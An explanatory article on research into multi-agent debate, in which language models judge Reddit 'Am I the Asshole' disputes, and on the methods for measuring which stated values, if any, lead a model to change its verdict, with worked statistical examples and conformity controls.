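# Which values persuade language models in debate, and how influence between models is measured

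## What happens when language models debate who is at fault?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It produces an answer one word at a time, choosing each word according to those probabilities. The text it receives, called the prompt, often consists of standing instructions (the system prompt) and a question. Because the model chooses words partly at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

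Engineers call a language model an agent when they give it a role and let it work over several steps. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages. Multi-agent debate is a simple case in which the agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Researchers mostly studied debate as a way to make models more accurate on questions with known answers. Developers are now exploring multi-agent systems for arbitration, dispute resolution and mental health support, where the questions have no known answers.

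Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate 1,000 everyday disputes in which someone asks whether they behaved badly. The main debaters were GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. All three date from early 2025 and newer models have since surpassed them, so the results may not apply to current models.

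### Two ways to run a debate

In a synchronous debate, all models answer at the same time. In round 1, each model receives the instructions and the dispute, commits to a verdict, and explains it in at most two paragraphs. If the verdicts differ, the models receive each other's verdicts and explanations and answer again. The debate ends when the models agree or have completed four rounds. Because they answer simultaneously, two models can each adopt the other's verdict in the same round and still disagree.

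In a round-robin debate, the models answer in turn, in the same order every round, and the debate again stops at agreement or after round 4. The first model gives its verdict and explanation, the second reads them before answering, and a third, if there is one, reads both earlier answers. Only the first model's initial verdict is therefore independent of the others. A change of verdict is measured from a model's own first-round verdict, so if a model follows the first speaker in round 1, that doesn't count as a change, however strong the influence was.

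Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that the "number one priority is to determine the correct verdict", and that they could change their minds but should not do so merely to reach consensus. The models often agreed in the first round, which left nothing to debate. In synchronous debate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed in round 1 on 66.1% of the disputes, agreed later on 24.5%, and never agreed on 9.4%. The models in the other two pairings agreed in round 1 on just over half of the disputes. Only the disputes on which the models initially disagreed provide evidence about persuasion.

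In one published transcript of a three-way round-robin debate, the models consider a 28-year-old man who refuses to spend his house savings on a trip to Disneyland in Florida. His girlfriend calls this a dealbreaker. Gemini answered first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude then blamed nobody, since the couple wanted different things, and GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude. Gemini kept its verdict in round 2, blamed both partners in round 3, and blamed nobody in round 4. By then it had received its peers' argument that stating a dealbreaker openly is a legitimate personal boundary, along with three rounds of answers in which it was outnumbered two to one. The transcript alone doesn't show which of these changed Gemini's verdict, or whether the verdict would have changed without them.

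The speaker is the model that sends a message, and the receiver is the model that reads it and may change its verdict. Each model usually takes both roles during a debate.

### The disputes and their verdicts

The disputes come from "Am I the Asshole", a community on the discussion site Reddit that has run since 2013. A user describes a conflict from their own life and asks whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, usually in a standard abbreviation, and their reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave the models the same five choices:

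| Abbreviation | Community's phrase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The narrator is at fault |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party is at fault |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Both are at fault |
| NAH | No assholes here | No one is at fault |
| INFO | Not enough info | The post leaves out something decisive |

In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from the Reddit community. Family was the most common setting, at 21% of posts. In 24% of posts, someone had failed to do what another person expected of them within a relationship. The community's users are not representative of the general population (44% of Reddit users are aged 18 to 29), but a follow-up survey of 510 people, matched to the US census, found similar dilemmas.

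Here is an invented case of this kind, used as an example throughout. The narrator's brother has lost his job and asks to move in for a while. The narrator says no, then asks whether that was wrong. Model A answers that no one is at fault, because people may decide who lives in their home. Model B answers that the narrator is at fault, because family members should take each other in when things go badly. The principle a model cites to explain its verdict is its stated value. Model A's is personal boundaries, and Model B's is family bonds. When Model A sends its explanation to Model B, it makes a value appeal, which is an argument that uses a stated value to support a verdict.

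Disputes like this one suit research on persuasion because each answer has a verdict and an explanation, which researchers can analyse separately. The verdict is one of five labels, so a program can detect when it changes. The explanation is in ordinary moral language, so a reader or another model can list the values in it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the 1,000 posts that most divided human commenters, out of 3,272 from January to March 2025. That choice favours cases where more than one verdict is defensible, and the posts were probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

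These debates are hard to score. If a model changes its answer to an arithmetic problem, anyone can check whether its peer corrected it or misled it, but there is no such check when Model B stops blaming the narrator. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) notes that correctness is undefined in normative judgment. The instructions ask the models to find "the correct verdict", but the experimenters themselves had no way to mark a verdict as correct.

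A model's verdict can also change without any debate, so it is not a fixed baseline for measuring influence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave single models 2,939 posts from the same community and the same three months, not only the most divisive ones, three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. Across four models, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts, even though the posts were identical. Identifying the verdict in a model's free-form advice also takes judgment. Two people who sorted the advice into the five categories agreed on 66.1% of the responses, and they agreed on whether the advice faulted the narrator in 88.7%.

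### Three ways to list values

Researchers who study which values persuade need a list of values to count. Three lists recur in this literature, and they differ in origin and in how finely they divide values.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) draws its list of values from the behaviour of a language model, Claude. The researchers, all at Anthropic, took 308,210 conversations from one week of February 2025 in which users had asked Claude for something that called for judgment. They used another Claude model to extract the values, counting any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response, whether Claude stated it or only acted on it. They found 3,307 distinct values and grouped them into a four-level hierarchy with five top-level categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Many are more virtues of a good assistant than moral principles,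 and the three most common were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen shortened this hierarchy for use on Reddit disputes. They started from a middle layer (276 groups by their count, 266 by that of Huang and colleagues) and kept the 110 groups that at least four of five judges, two humans and three AIs, considered moral. They then reduced these to 48 through trial runs, manual review and merging. Both of the example's reasons are on the final list, as "Consent and personal boundaries" and "Family bonds and cohesion". As its users acknowledge, the list is slanted toward what one family of models expresses while assisting people, so other models' reasons may fit it less well.

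The Schwartz Value Survey is a questionnaire for humans. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) describes its 57 abstract items, such as "equality" and "wealth", which respondents rate from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The items measure ten basic values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, self-direction (independent thought and action) conflicts with conformity, tradition and security, and benevolence (care for the people close to oneself) conflicts with power and achievement.

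Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory, which describes what people find moral without endorsing it. They believe evolution prepared the intuitions behind morality and cultures then built on them. The version most relevant here has six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used these six to compare the moral priorities of models playing different characters. The models argued in turn over 131 Reddit disputes on which human raters had split evenly. Six categories are easy to compare across studies, but so short a list can miss distinctions that matter in daily life, which is partly why Yudkin and colleagues built their own catalogue of 29 dilemma types.

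The two reasons in the brother's case would land roughly as follows.

| List | Reason for declining | Reason for hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the Wild (48 values) | Consent and personal boundaries | Family bonds and cohesion |
| Schwartz's ten values | Self-direction | Benevolence, or tradition |
| Moral foundations | Liberty | Loyalty, or care |

The right-hand column shows why a finding that "family" appeals persuade can't be translated automatically from one list of values to another. If Model B's reason is that the brother needs help, Schwartz's scheme classes it as benevolence, which is not opposed to self-direction. If the reason is that families have always done this, the scheme classes it as tradition, and the two models' values are on opposite sides of the circle.

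### Three questions about values and verdicts

It is easy to run together three things that an experiment might measure.

Counting the values in a model's explanations shows which values it cites, but those values may not be what produced its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that explanations may be rationalisations, written to fit a verdict already reached. For example, Model B might blame the narrator because the narrators of most similar posts in its training data were blamed, and mention family bonds because such verdicts usually mention them.

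To find out which of a model's own values give way under pressure, a researcher measures how strongly the model endorses a value, shows it peers who endorse or reject that value, and measures again. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) did this with 56 values from the Schwartz survey, turning each into ten yes-or-no questions such as "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" The model isn't asked to settle a dispute or assign blame, so the test measures only how much its endorsement changes, if at all.

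The question about persuasion is which values change a model's verdict when another model states them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen approach it through inherited values, which a model adopts from its opponent along with a new verdict. They treat these as a stand-in for the values that persuaded the model.

A model's verdicts and values can change independently. Suppose Model B cites family bonds in nearly every explanation, and its endorsement of family loyalty stays the same whatever its peers write. It may still drop its verdict against the narrator after reading Model A's appeal to personal boundaries, because it no longer treats giving up one's home as part of family loyalty. A model's endorsement of family loyalty might also fall from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale without changing any of its verdicts.

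### Probability, odds and log-odds

A model's verdict can vary from one run to the next, so the natural measure of an appeal's effect is how far it shifts the probability of a verdict. Many studies report these shifts as odds or log-odds. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

If Model B on its own answers "no one is at fault" in 20 of 100 runs, the probability is 0.2 and the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If it gives that answer in 50 of 100 runs after reading Model A's appeal, the odds are now 1. The appeal has multiplied the odds by 4 (the odds ratio) and raised the log-odds by 1.39, from −1.39 to 0. If another model already gives this answer in 80 of 100 runs, its odds are 4, and an appeal with the same odds ratio would raise them to 16, a probability of about 0.94. The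 two effects are equal on the log-odds scale, although the probability rises by 30 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second.

Log-odds are therefore useful for comparing receivers that start with different probabilities of giving a verdict. They can also mislead, because a large odds ratio may reflect very few changed verdicts when the starting probability is close to 0 or 1. With more than two possible answers, researchers can compare any two by subtracting the logarithm of one probability from that of the other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen use log-odds to estimate inertia, a model's tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict, and conformity, its tendency to give the verdict others have already given.

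## Which values do models take over when they change their verdict?

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, an earlier version of the study described above, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) looked for persuasive values among inherited values, those a model takes over from its opponent when it changes its verdict. Claude and Gemini often took over GPT's appeals to personal liberty, and GPT most often took over empathy. But GPT rarely changed its verdict, so its result rests on very few debates. Much of the overall pattern would also appear even if every value persuaded equally well.

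### How often each model changed its verdict

The three models debated the 1,000 disputes in pairs. To find the disputes that most divided people, Sachdeva and van Nuenen took up to 100 comments on each post, sorted them by verdict and computed the entropy of the verdict shares. Entropy is zero when all commenters give the same verdict and highest when they divide evenly among the five verdicts. The researchers ran each debate only once, so the totals are more reliable than any single result.

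The change-of-verdict rate is the share of disputes in which a model changed its first-round verdict. In synchronous debate, Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of its disputes with GPT, and GPT changed in 3.1%. Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2% of its disputes with GPT, and GPT changed in 0.6%. These percentages count all 1,000 disputes, including those that ended immediately because both models agreed. The right-hand column below excludes those, so it better shows how readily a model changed its verdict when the other model disagreed.

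| Pairing | Model | Changed verdict, share of all disputes | Changed verdict, share of disputes with initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Claude | 28.2% | 83% |
| | GPT | 3.1% | 9% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude | 34.1% | roughly 70% |
| | Gemini | 33.3% | roughly 70% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT | 0.6% | 1% |
| | Gemini | 41.2% | 89% |

Claude and GPT initially disagreed on 339 disputes. Claude changed its verdict in about 282 of these and GPT in about 31. GPT changed its verdict in six of its 464 disagreements with Gemini. It changed its verdict this rarely only in synchronous debate. When it spoke after another model, it often gave that model's verdict.

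A model can change its verdict without adopting its opponent's. For example, Gemini might first blame the narrator and then blame both parties, while GPT blames only the other party throughout. A count of changed verdicts therefore includes partial concessions and changes that bring the models no closer to agreement.

### From explanations to inherited values

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each explanation with up to five values from the list of 48 they had distilled from Huang and colleagues' hierarchy. They instructed it to include only values that the writer used in determining fault, so that values mentioned just to politely acknowledge the opponent's argument would not count.

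To shorten the list of 110 values classed as moral, the researchers had Gemini label explanations from 100 randomly chosen disputes five times and looked at which values kept turning up. They then reviewed the values by hand, considering how often each occurred and how relevant it was to everyday disputes, and merged 16 that tended to occur together. A shorter list makes the labels more consistent, but merging two values hides any difference in how persuasive they are.

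An inherited value is one that the receiver cites after changing its verdict and that only its opponent cited in the first round. In the case of the brother who asks to move in, suppose Model B first blames the narrator and cites family bonds and empathy, while Model A blames no one and cites personal boundaries and honest communication. Model B then switches to blaming no one and cites personal boundaries and empathy. Personal boundaries is the only inherited value, because Model B had cited empathy from the start and never cited honest communication. A value that Model A first cites in a later rebuttal doesn't count either, even if that rebuttal persuaded Model B.

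The models initially cited different values. GPT cited "Consent and personal boundaries", "Personal autonomy" and "Honest communication" more often than Claude did, while Claude more often cited "Constructive dialogue", "Conflict resolution and reconciliation" and "Emotional intelligence and regulation". GPT differed from Gemini in a similar way but by a larger margin, citing "Consent and personal boundaries" roughly 17% more often.

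When Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts in debates with GPT, they often inherited its personal-liberty values. GPT most often inherited "Empathy and understanding" from Claude. No value it inherited from Gemini reached statistical significance, but GPT changed only six verdicts in those debates, so hardly any value could have. The 31 verdicts GPT changed in debates with Claude are also too few to rank values reliably. If GPT had inherited a value in 5 of those 31 debates, or 16%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 33%, which includes the rates for values inherited in three or eight debates.

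### Frequent values look persuasive

A receiver can inherit a value only if the speaker has cited it and the receiver has not, so one value can appear more persuasive than another just because it has more chances to be inherited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speaker cites autonomy in 50% of its first-round messages and empathy in 20%, while the receiver cites autonomy in 20% and empathy in 50%. If the two models choose their values independently, the receiver could inherit autonomy in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of debates and empathy in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

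Now suppose both values are equally persuasive, so that a receiver that changes its verdict takes up each value in 30% of its opportunities to do so.

| | Autonomy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker cites the value | 50% | 20% |
| Receiver does not cite it at first | 80% | 50% |
| Opportunity to inherit | 40% | 10% |
| Receiver inherits the value | 12% | 3% |
| Inherited, as a share of opportunities | 30% | 30% |

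Autonomy and empathy have the same rate, 30%, when their counts are divided by their opportunities (12/40 and 3/10). Ranking the values by the fourth row would make autonomy look four times as persuasive, because it had four times as many opportunities. With real debates, an analyst can count the opportunities directly and needn't assume that the models choose their values independently.

The same example is more troubling for the published result when the two models swap roles. Empathy then has 40% of the opportunities and autonomy 10%, so the second model appears to find empathy four times as persuasive. Each model appears to be persuaded most by the value its opponent cites most often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen reported nearly this pattern: GPT favours personal liberty and the others inherit it from GPT, while Claude favours empathetic communication and GPT inherits empathy from Claude.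 The same pattern would appear if all values were equally persuasive and the models differed only in how often they cited each one.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often GPT could have inherited empathy from Claude. Claude cited "Empathy and understanding" in 29.7% of its messages to GPT, and GPT cited it in 26.2% of its own. GPT could inherit the value only where Claude had cited it and GPT had not, which gives about 0.297 × 0.738 = 22% of debates, or about seven of the 31 in which GPT changed its verdict. The estimate is crude because the shares cover all messages, not only first-round messages in disputed cases, and because GPT may have changed its verdict more often where Claude appealed to empathy. Even twice as many opportunities would be too few to distinguish persuasiveness from chance.

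Models normally cite some values much more often than others. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge 1,618 disputes from the same Reddit community and sorted the values in their explanations into 60 groups. The top ten groups accounted for 81.6% of all mentions. Autonomy made up 22.3%, compared with 4.7% for honesty and 3.6% for justice. Among human commenters, autonomy made up only 5.5% of mentions and the top ten values 35.2%. A raw count of the values that such models take over when they change their verdict will therefore tend to put autonomy near the top and justice near the bottom, regardless of how persuasive each value is.

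Frequent use can also make a value less likely to be inherited. If both models cite a value in 90% of their messages, the receiver can inherit it in only 9% of debates. A value that both models already accept might decide many disputes, for example when one model shows the other what the value implies, yet almost never be counted as inherited.

Dividing by opportunities doesn't account for receivers that might have cited the value anyway. Linguists face the same problem when they study how people in conversation come to talk alike. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011), which examines function words such as articles and prepositions, replaces the usual correlation between two speakers with a measure of whether one person's use of, say, an article triggers its use in the other's reply. The matching comparison for values is between receivers whose opponent cited autonomy and receivers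 whose opponent did not. If 30% of the first group and 25% of the second newly cite autonomy, at most five percentage points reflect the opponent's influence.

Another way to estimate this background rate is to pair the words of people who never spoke to each other and count the expressions they share. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), a study of how partners settle on shared names for objects, did this for 21 human pairs and found only 14 shared expressions, spread over 8 pairs. The shared vocabulary of the real human pairs must therefore have come mostly from their conversations. Language models, as the paper's title indicates, used similar words without adapting them to a particular partner.

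The same check would be possible for the debates about fault, because all three models judged the same 1,000 disputes. When Claude changed its verdict in a debate with GPT, an analyst could compare Claude's new explanation with Gemini's first-round message on the same dispute, which Claude never saw in that debate. If Claude appears to take over as many values from Gemini's message as from GPT's, the values come from the dispute and not from the opponent. As in every comparison of this kind, the messages from Gemini and GPT would have to support the same verdict.

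### Some values accompany some verdicts

In the brother's case, a model that blames the brother for demanding a room will probably mention personal boundaries, since he crossed one. A model that blames no one will probably express sympathy for both sides. A model may change its verdict because of an argument, a tendency to agree or chance, but in each case it must explain the new verdict, and the explanation will contain the values that normally go with it. The opponent has already been defending a similar verdict with similar values, so the model that switched appears to have taken them from the opponent.

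The direction of the changes makes this a serious possibility. In debates with GPT that began in disagreement, Claude moved from blaming both parties to blaming only the other party in 26.5%, and from blaming no one to blaming the other party in 15.3%. Gemini's most common change against GPT was from blaming the narrator to blaming the other party (32.5%). GPT's most common change against Claude was from blaming the other party to blaming no one (4.7%, or about 16 debates). The models that took over personal liberty therefore often moved towards verdicts that clear the narrator and blame the other party, while the model that took over empathy often moved towards blaming no one.

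Models also change their verdicts in the same direction when they have no opponent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered the wording, narrative perspective or framing of posts and had single models judge them again. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed in 54.0% of cases and verdicts that everyone was at fault in 50.6%, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other party was at fault. Most of the changed verdicts blamed the other party, which was also the most common initial verdict. Claude's most frequent changes against GPT follow the same pattern, so some of them may reflect how unstable its first verdict was and how common the new one is. Any value that usually accompanies blame of the other party would become more common as a result.

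The opportunity correction doesn't solve the problem, as another invented example shows. Suppose a model cites personal boundaries in 60% of its explanations when it blames the other party and in 30% when it blames no one. For empathy, the shares are 20% and 60%. In 100 debates, the model changes from blaming no one to blaming the other party by chance, regardless of what its opponent wrote. The opponent always blames the other party and cites each value as often as the model does for that verdict.

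Personal boundaries then has 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 opportunities. The model cites it after 60% of them, giving about 25 inherited values. Empathy has 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 opportunities, and the model cites it after 20% of them, giving about 2. The opponent's reasons had no effect in this example, yet personal boundaries looks three times as persuasive as empathy even when inherited values are counted as a share of opportunities.

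An analyst can correct this by comparing receivers that switched to the same verdict. Among those that ended up blaming the other party, the analyst would check whether receivers whose opponent cited personal boundaries cite that value more often than receivers whose opponent did not. In the example, both groups cite it in 60% of cases, so the difference is zero, as it should be. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had each model judge all 1,000 disputes alone three times and explain its verdict each time. They used these runs to compare verdicts, but labelling the explanations would show how often each model cites a value with each verdict when no opponent can influence it.

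Holding the verdict fixed divides the data further. This would be feasible for Claude and Gemini, which changed their verdicts hundreds of times. GPT moved to blaming no one only about 16 times, and those cases would have to cover all 48 values.

With these corrections, we can tell which values a model takes over from its opponent. They can't show that a value caused the change, because a count of inherited values leaves out every debate in which the model kept its verdict. Suppose GPT appeals to personal boundaries in 200 of 300 debates, and Claude gives way in 160 of those 200. In the other 100, GPT appeals to something else and Claude gives way in 80. Claude gives way 80% of the time in both groups, so the appeal to personal boundaries did nothing to change its verdict, even though Claude may cite them in most of its 160 new explanations. A model can also settle on a verdict first and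 find reasons afterwards, in which case an inherited value would be a result of the change.

### How reliable the value labels are

All of these comparisons depend on the labels, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen checked using value similarity (the Jaccard index). This is the number of values two explanations share divided by the number of distinct values across both. If one explanation cites personal boundaries, autonomy and honest communication, and the other cites family bonds, empathy and honest communication, they share one of five distinct values, so their similarity is 0.2. Two explanations with five values each score 0.25 if they share two values, 0.43 if they share three and 0.67 if they share four.

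The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the explanations again and gave the same task to two other models. They also compared Gemini's labels for 100 explanations with those of one of the paper's two authors. The scores appear below, beside the similarity between debaters.

| What the index compares | Value similarity |
|---|---|
| The same explanation, labelled twice by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 |
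| The same explanation, labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | 0.55 |
| The same explanation, labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash and a human | 0.53 |
| The same explanation, labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 |
| Explanations by two debaters who agree on the verdict | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Explanations by two debaters who disagree | 0.27 to 0.32 |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that careful readers may reasonably disagree about which values a text contains, so nobody should expect a perfect score. Comparing debaters is still informative, because those who agree are clearly more similar than those who disagree. The practical maximum is about 0.64, the score when the same model labels identical text twice. Claude and GPT score 0.48 when they agree, which is not far below the 0.53 that Gemini and a human reach when both label the same text. The raw score may therefore understate how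 many values the two debaters share.

Labelling errors matter more for inherited values. Suppose the labeller has a 20% chance of missing any value that is present. It would score about 0.67 against itself, close to the measured 0.64. Suppose also that Model A cites empathy, and Model B cites it both before and after changing its verdict. The labeller will wrongly report empathy as inherited whenever it misses it in Model B's first explanation but catches it in the other two messages, which happens in 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 13% of such cases.

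The labeller's errors may also depend on the verdict. Its instructions listed the five verdict labels and stated that each text assigns one of them. If it associates blaming the other party with personal boundaries, it could add the personal boundaries label to explanations that barely mention them, making the link between that verdict and that value look stronger than it is.

The Jaccard index also counts only exact matches, so it treats closely related values as if they were unrelated. As a check, Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave half credit for values from the same cluster of the original hierarchy. The similarity between Claude and GPT rose from 0.484 to 0.502 when they agreed and from 0.324 to 0.353 when they disagreed, so the gap narrowed only slightly. The researchers also repeated the similarity analysis with GPT-5's labels and found the same pattern. These checks support the finding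 that debaters who agree cite similar values. The ranking of inherited values would need a separate check, in which a second labeller identifies those values independently, because two labellers can agree on average similarity and still disagree about which value was new.

### Prompting the models for empathy

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also instructed the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, then repeated the synchronous debates. All the models cited that value more often.

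| Model | Opponent | Share of messages citing empathy, original prompt | Share with the empathy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT | 0.297 | 0.403 |
| GPT | Claude | 0.262 | 0.492 |
| Claude | Gemini | 0.293 | 0.378 |
| Gemini | Claude | 0.290 | 0.396 |
| GPT | Gemini | 0.244 | 0.477 |
| Gemini | GPT | 0.311 | 0.433 |

GPT's use of empathy against Claude nearly doubled, from 26.2% to 49.2% of its messages. (The published table lists the increase as 46.7% because it divides the difference by the higher figure. Dividing by the original share gives 88%.) The number of rounds per debate and how often the models changed their verdicts stayed largely the same.

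GPT changed its verdict only slightly more often, if at all, when the researchers had Claude make more appeals to empathy. This counts against the idea that empathy is strongly persuasive in these debates. It also casts some doubt on using inherited values as a stand-in for persuasion, since empathy was the value GPT inherited most often, which seemed to suggest that GPT was especially open to such appeals.

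Still, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Suppose an appeal to empathy makes the receiver ten percentage points more likely to change its verdict. The share of GPT's messages containing such appeals rose by 23 points, so Claude's rate of change would rise by only about 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 points. With about 340 disputed cases in each run and a rate of 83%, two runs typically differ by about 3 points by chance. The expected effect on GPT is smaller still, because Claude's use of empathy rose by only 11 points.

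The prompt also went to both debaters. When the receiver already cites empathy more often, an appeal to empathy gives it less new information. Steering only the speaker would have avoided this and shown whether the receiver responds to the appeal or only to its own instructions.

Empathy can also support opposite verdicts. In one published transcript, a 17-year-old refuses to spend time with a half-sister the family has only recently discovered, or with her young daughter. Claude and GPT both blamed him in the first round and said he lacked empathy for the newcomers. In the case of the brother who lost his job, a model could use empathy to blame the narrator, or empathise with both sides and blame no one. More empathy in the messages might then push verdicts in opposite directions, with little change in the total. A test of this kind would have to record which party the speaker wants the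 receiver to sympathise with.

Changing the goal of the debate affected how often GPT changed its verdict much more than additional talk of empathy did. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that consensus and the correct answer were equally important, GPT changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Agreement between Claude and GPT rose only from 90.6% to 93.8% of disputes, partly because models sometimes swapped positions when they answered simultaneously.

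### From the early claim to newer models

*Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, an early workshop abstract, states that "specific values are more effective at driving changes in verdicts". The abstract of the 2025 paper contained a similar sentence, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen dropped the claim from the abstract of the 2026 version. Dropping it fits their evidence better, because they observed which values appear in explanations after a model changes its verdict, and the one value they deliberately increased had little visible effect.

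Additional debates used three more models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The results cover debate length and how often the models changed their verdicts, but don't include a new ranking of the values models took over. DeepSeek blamed the other party in about 91% of disputes, even more often than GPT did. A model that favors one verdict this strongly gives researchers little chance to observe which values accompany changes to other verdicts.

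All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the inherited-values analysis on current ones. The closest recent work measures how often models change their positions, and its results vary widely. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models kept their initial choice throughout the debate in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Forcing a peer to disagree only slightly raised the share of cases in which the recipient changed its choice, from 6.4% to 7.7%. But when models reported strong agreement with a peer that had opposed them, they switched in 55% to 100% of cases.

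Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was much easier to bring to agreement in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026). On questions involving moral trade-offs, debate raised the share of unanimous answers by 37 percentage points compared with no communication. The two papers use different questions and procedures, so the contrast is weak evidence of whether newer or larger models are generally harder to sway.

If current models changed their verdicts on everyday disputes as rarely as those in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, 1,000 debates would yield only about 34 to 78 changes per model. Splitting these by new verdict, and again by whether the opponent had cited a given value, would leave a handful of debates in each group. Ranking even a few values in a replication would then take many thousands of debates, or a design that controls which appeal each model reads.

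## How much of a changed verdict is due to the argument?

A simple before-and-after comparison attributes every changed verdict to the opponent, including those that would have changed anyway. Debate makes this overestimate worse because only disputes that begin in disagreement reach a second round. A model is more likely to disagree with its opponent when its first verdict is one it gives less often, and such a verdict is more likely to change even without an argument.

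Suppose that, in the case of the brother who asks to move in, Model A always blames no one, while Model B, on its own, blames no one in 70% of runs and the narrator in 30%. A debate ends when the models agree, so it continues only if Model B blamed the narrator. If Model B then answered afresh, unaffected by anything Model A wrote, it would blame no one in 70% of these continuing debates. This effect, which statisticians call regression to the mean, would produce a change-of-verdict rate of 70%, with every change towards Model A's verdict, even though Model A had no influence.

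Researchers can separate the causes of a changed verdict by varying what they show the receiver before it answers again. In a self-reflection control, they show it its own earlier answer but nothing from its peers. In a stance-only condition, they add its peers' answers without the reasons. A third condition includes the reasons.

### Answers that change without a peer

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran all three conditions on five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in subjects from law to physics. All five received the same prompt and ran at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. They still disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these lacked second-round data. The remaining 1,040 questions, each answered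 by five copies, gave 5,200 cases.

In every case, the model answered again in three separate calls, one per condition, each starting from the same first answer. Each prompt ended with the same request to reconsider the question.

| What the model saw besides its own earlier answer | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (self-reflection) | 36.98% |
| Four peers' answers (stance-only) | 46.85% |
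| Four peers' answers and their reasoning | 50.56% |

More than a third of the answers changed when the model saw no peers. Seeing the peers' answers added 9.9 percentage points, and reading their reasoning added another 3.7, bringing the total to half in the full debate. A before-and-after comparison of the full debate would suggest that peers caused all of these changes.

The 37% figure for GPT-4o depends on the questions and the instruction. It applies to questions on which identical copies had already disagreed, where the model is least stable. The effect of the instruction shows up in a test by Hao and colleagues, who showed GPT-4o its earlier answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

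Other models differ even more. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers under self-reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. A baseline measured on one model therefore can't be subtracted from another model's debate results. The control needs to use the same model, questions and instruction as the debate.

### Subtracting the changes that would have happened anyway

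Subtracting the rate at which a model changes its answers alone from the rate when it sees its peers' answers gives only a net effect, because peers can prevent changes as well as cause them. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07% of its answers alone but only 47.83% when it saw its peers' answers. The difference is minus 26 points, even though some of its answers did change to match a peer's. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing peers' answers made this unstable model vary less.

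They therefore compared the conditions case by case. They define strict conformity as a case in which the model keeps its answer under self-reflection but switches to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition. Of the 5,200 cases, 1,923 changed under self-reflection, which leaves 3,277 stable ones. In 960 of these, the model adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers, so the strict-conformity rate is 960 / 3,277 = 29.3%.

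The stance-only condition produced 2,436 changed answers. In 1,342 of these cases, the answer had also changed under self-reflection, and in another 134 the model moved to an answer that no peer had given. The remaining 960 changes (39%) were counted as conformity. Counting all 2,436 would have inflated that figure by a factor of 2.5.

The full breakdown separates the cases in which only the reasoning made a difference.

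| What happened to the first answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed under self-reflection | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, but the model adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Stable in both of those conditions, but the model adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Stable in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32.4% |

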